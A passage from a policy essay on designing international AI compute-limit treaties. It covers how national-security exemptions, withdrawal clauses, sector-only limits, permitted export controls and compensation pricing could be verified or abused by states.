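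The boundary between training and inference is less clear in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and is then adjusted to favour the successful attempts. Making the attempts is inference, and only the adjustment changes the model. A state could use 100,000 exempt chips to produce the attempts and send the results to a smaller monitored site for the adjustment. The MIRI draft counts reinforcement learning as training, but inspectors at the smaller site would have to know where the attempts came from to count the operations behind them. Exempt chips could also generate text that a company uses to train another model. The agreement would therefore need to count work done for training wherever it takes place, and inspectors would need to monitor what leaves the exempt site.

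This design would still allow many military uses. An army could take a commercial model that met the limit and run it on its own secret data. It could also adapt the model, because the MIRI draft allows up to 10^23 FLOP of further training, though inspectors would have to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP. A small unmonitored allowance for adaptation would make the exemption more attractive. If each adaptation run used 10^22 FLOP, 1,000 chips could finish one in about seven hours.

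Governments might still refuse because their armies would depend on models that companies trained. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that a supplier may object to some military uses. A ministry could avoid that problem by training its own model below the ceiling, but a better-funded company might produce a stronger one within the same limit.

### Keeping exempt models inside the military

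A more generous agreement would let militaries train above the ceiling but forbid them to pass the results to companies. Companies would then have much less commercial reason to falsely label a training run as military, because they could not sell the model they had paid to train.

Inspectors would have to check more than the model file, because a company could also distil an exempt model or use research done with it. For example, an exempt model might help government scientists discover a training method that needs half as much compute. They could describe the method to a company in a few pages, without transferring the model or any of its answers. The company could then train a better model within the limit, and inspectors might have no reason to suspect that the idea came from an exempt project.

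The design's value depends on why the parties want a limit. If they mainly worry that companies will gain an unfair commercial lead, strict controls on transfers could preserve much of the agreement. If they fear the model itself, the controls do much less, because an army would still have it. Scher and colleagues argue that once a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments must control its use as well as its training. They add that a model able to automate AI research would raise the same problem, because it could find algorithms that make limits on hardware less effective. An exemption for very large military training runs would let armies create the kind of model the agreement is meant to prevent.

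### Withdrawing instead of claiming an exemption

With a right to withdraw, inspectors don't have to decide whether a project is military. A withdrawing state must obey the limit until its notice period ends, and afterwards it is openly outside the agreement. Its partners can then decide whether to leave too. A state could free itself from the limit by falsely claiming danger, but that claim would not let it exceed the limit in secret.

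A state's reason for leaving the agreement would be hard to check. Finke rates withdrawal for "extraordinary events" high for preserving sovereignty but low for verifiability. He also rates it low for accuracy, meaning that a withdrawal would be a poor sign that the risks of AI had been addressed. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, George W. Bush said it needed defences against terrorists and "rogue states". North Korea blamed hostile American policy when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many parties still do not recognise that withdrawal.

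Notice periods in other agreements vary widely. New START required three months' notice and the original START treaty six. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years' notice but did not require a state to give a reason. Finke's proposed four months is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 agreements in a 2010 study he cites. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires 12 months' notice and keeps a state bound beyond that if it is in an armed conflict, which is roughly the reverse of a national-security exemption.

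Finke's four months give much less protection against a departing signatory that already has the chips, because he had countries outside the agreement in mind. With a million H100-equivalents, such a state could complete a 10^26 FLOP run within three days of leaving. Scher and colleagues therefore require 12 months' notice, during which the state must send its large clusters and chip-making equipment abroad or make them permanently unusable. Its partners could attack its facilities later if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

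A right to leave without its chips would do little to help a government that feared falling behind. Finke's version would help more, but he would drop the clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Neither version suits an army with a permanent need for secrecy, because its government would have to leave the whole agreement to protect one project.

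### Limits on only one sector

Some researchers would monitor only military AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that compute limits on general-purpose models are contentious because they could harm innovation, privacy and economic competitiveness. They hypothesize that compute is more closely linked to specific dangers in military AI than in AI generally, and they propose research to test this. If the link proved strong, states could build tamper-resistant monitoring for military computing and leave other development alone.

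The state would then be tempted to label military work as civilian. A defence ministry could ask a company to train a general-purpose model and buy access once it was finished. The state's 900,000 chips that were non-exempt in the earlier example would now escape the limit. Together they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days, and monitoring the army's own 100,000 chips would not detect it.

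Fujimoto and Benz define military AI systems as those that a state's armed forces develop, operate or use. Under that definition a commercial model becomes military when an army adopts it, which may be months after training. They acknowledge that civilian and military AI are difficult to separate, which could make verification even harder than it has been for biological weapons. They also doubt that all the leading military powers would currently agree to make such systems more transparent. A narrower rule, such as a limit on models trained mainly on weapons data, might work better, but it would not cover general-purpose models.

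Other proposals cover only civilian AI. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international organisation that would certify whether each country regulated its civilian AI properly. Members could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to export chips to them. This could put pressure on a government that let companies sell models falsely labelled as military, but it would not limit models used only by the military.

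Trager and Ben Harack worked on both that report and the 2025 study by Harack and colleagues, which allows for a treaty that also covers sensitive military uses. This assumption was deliberately pessimistic, so it doesn't show that the two men had rejected civilian-only agreements, but it accounts for the possibility that states will want to restrict their rivals' militaries too. The study also recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. This would help under several of these designs, because an inspector could visit a military cluster without walking through the rest of the base.

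### Permitted controls: purpose, name or effect

An agreement must also specify which actions against other parties remain exempt. It could permit controls imposed for a security purpose, list the permitted controls by name, or make each control's exemption depend on its effect.

Article XII of the MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, covers sabotage, seizures and military attacks to stop the development of superintelligence. It limits these actions mainly by their purpose, and a state may not use them as a pretext for regime change or for taking territory or resources. The state must publish its purpose, identify its targets and say what would end the action. The Executive Council then reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate. But the Council normally acts by consensus, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

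Chip bans would receive even less scrutiny, because the draft treats trade restrictions and sanctions as milder steps to try before an attack and does not require the same public statement for them. Under Article VI, the technical body would presumptively approve chip sales between members, but the United States would not be obliged to sell. A government could therefore revive an export ban without clearly breaking Article VI, even though that article was supposed to reward membership.

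Suppose a different agreement lets China buy 200,000 H100-equivalents a year from American companies. The United States later introduces a new restriction, citing cyberattacks, and deliveries fall to 120,000. If the agreement permits any control with a security purpose, China has to show that the cyberattacks were a pretext. If the agreement lists the permitted controls by name, China only has to show that the new one isn't on the list. If the rule is about effects, China can point to the shortfall of 80,000 H100-equivalents.

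The list would have to name the controls that could remain, whereas the Iran deal named the sanctions to be lifted. If the deal had instead listed the sanctions that were permitted, a new terrorism designation of Iran's central bank would have breached it, whatever the motive.

Governments would resist a closed list because they cannot foresee every threat. If American officials found that a Chinese company was passing its chips to the military, they would want to stop sales at once. The agreement could let them add a control after 90 days' notice, or immediately in an emergency, provided they compensated China for the lost chips. The agreement would need to cap orders during the notice period, or Chinese companies could stockpile chips before the control took effect.

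The United States could provide the compensation as computing time at monitored data centres outside China. This would replace much of what civilian users had lost without adding to the chips China would keep if the agreement collapsed. China might object that the United States could cut off the service at any time, so the parties might use data centres in a third country. They could check deliveries and hours of service without deciding whether the original accusation was true.

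### Putting a price on each claim

Requiring compensation is one way to penalize the use of an escape clause. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner (2001) explained the theory in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*. Governments that sign a trade agreement can't predict when domestic pressure will make its rules too hard to follow. Without an escape clause, they may refuse to sign, or abandon the agreement in a crisis. The clause lets them suspend a promise temporarily, accept a penalty and remain members. Governments will use the clause too often if there is no penalty, but too large a penalty will stop them from using it even when they need to.

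The price of claiming a national-security exemption must be higher than the gain from a false claim and lower than the value of a genuine one. Suppose a tariff is worth $1 billion to a government in an ordinary year and $5 billion in a crisis. If the government must pay its trading partners $3 billion to impose the tariff, it will do so only in a crisis. The partners don't need to investigate whether the crisis is real, because the government's willingness to pay is evidence that it is.

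The condition can fail when an exempt run could give the claimant a lead in AI. Suppose that an army values an exempt run at $2 billion because the model would help it sort intelligence, while a company expects to earn $20 billion from a model that its competitors may not train. A price of $3 billion would deter only the army, and a price of $21 billion would deter both. Because the company values the exemption more, any price high enough to deter its false claim would also deter the army's honest one.

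An AI lead also lasts longer than a suspended tariff obligation, because a government can remove its tariff when the crisis ends but can keep a model it has trained. Its partners may also be unable to impose a penalty. Finke assumes that they could not shut down one another's AI development, so a great power would obey mainly to protect its reputation. A government that expected a decisive advantage might accept the damage to its reputation.

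How much a government thinks it could gain by cheating depends on what it believes about AI. Scher and colleagues say that whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence might gain unrivalled economic and military power. On that view, almost no burden that a government could bear would deter it from cheating. But they also think that nobody yet knows how to build such a system safely and that building one would probably cause human extinction. A government that agreed would see no benefit in cheating, and even a modest burden might deter it. The exemption clause is least reliable when one government expects to win the race and the others expect a disaster.

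The parties could make the condition easier to meet by first reducing what a company can gain from a false claim. If the quota were small, a company might expect to gain only $1 billion from using the exempt chips. A price of $1.5 billion would then deter the company without excluding an army that valued the chips at $2 billion. Controls on transfers would reduce the company's gain further. These figures are invented, and real governments would have strong reasons to misstate their own, but a quota at least sets an upper limit on the computing the parties are pricing.

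They could also require a state to switch off ordinary chips, perhaps ten for every exempt chip it used. In the earlier example, a state that exempted 7,900 chips would have to switch off 79,000 others, or about 8% of its stock. Inspectors could confirm that those chips were off before the exempt work began, so nobody would have to collect a fine from a state that had already gained its lead.

Alternatively, each exemption claim could automatically give every other party the same extra allowance. That would remove much of the claimant's relative advantage, which is often what a state in a race wants most. But it would also raise the total amount of training, and a party that wanted a looser limit could claim an exemption just to loosen the limit for everyone.

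Putting a price on exemptions suits chip bans better than exempt training. A ban is public, and the government that imposes it can lift it. If the United States withheld 80,000 chips on suspicion of military use, it could release them once the suspicion proved unfounded and compensate China for the delay. China would still have lost time, and in a close race even a few months might be worth more to the United States than the compensation.
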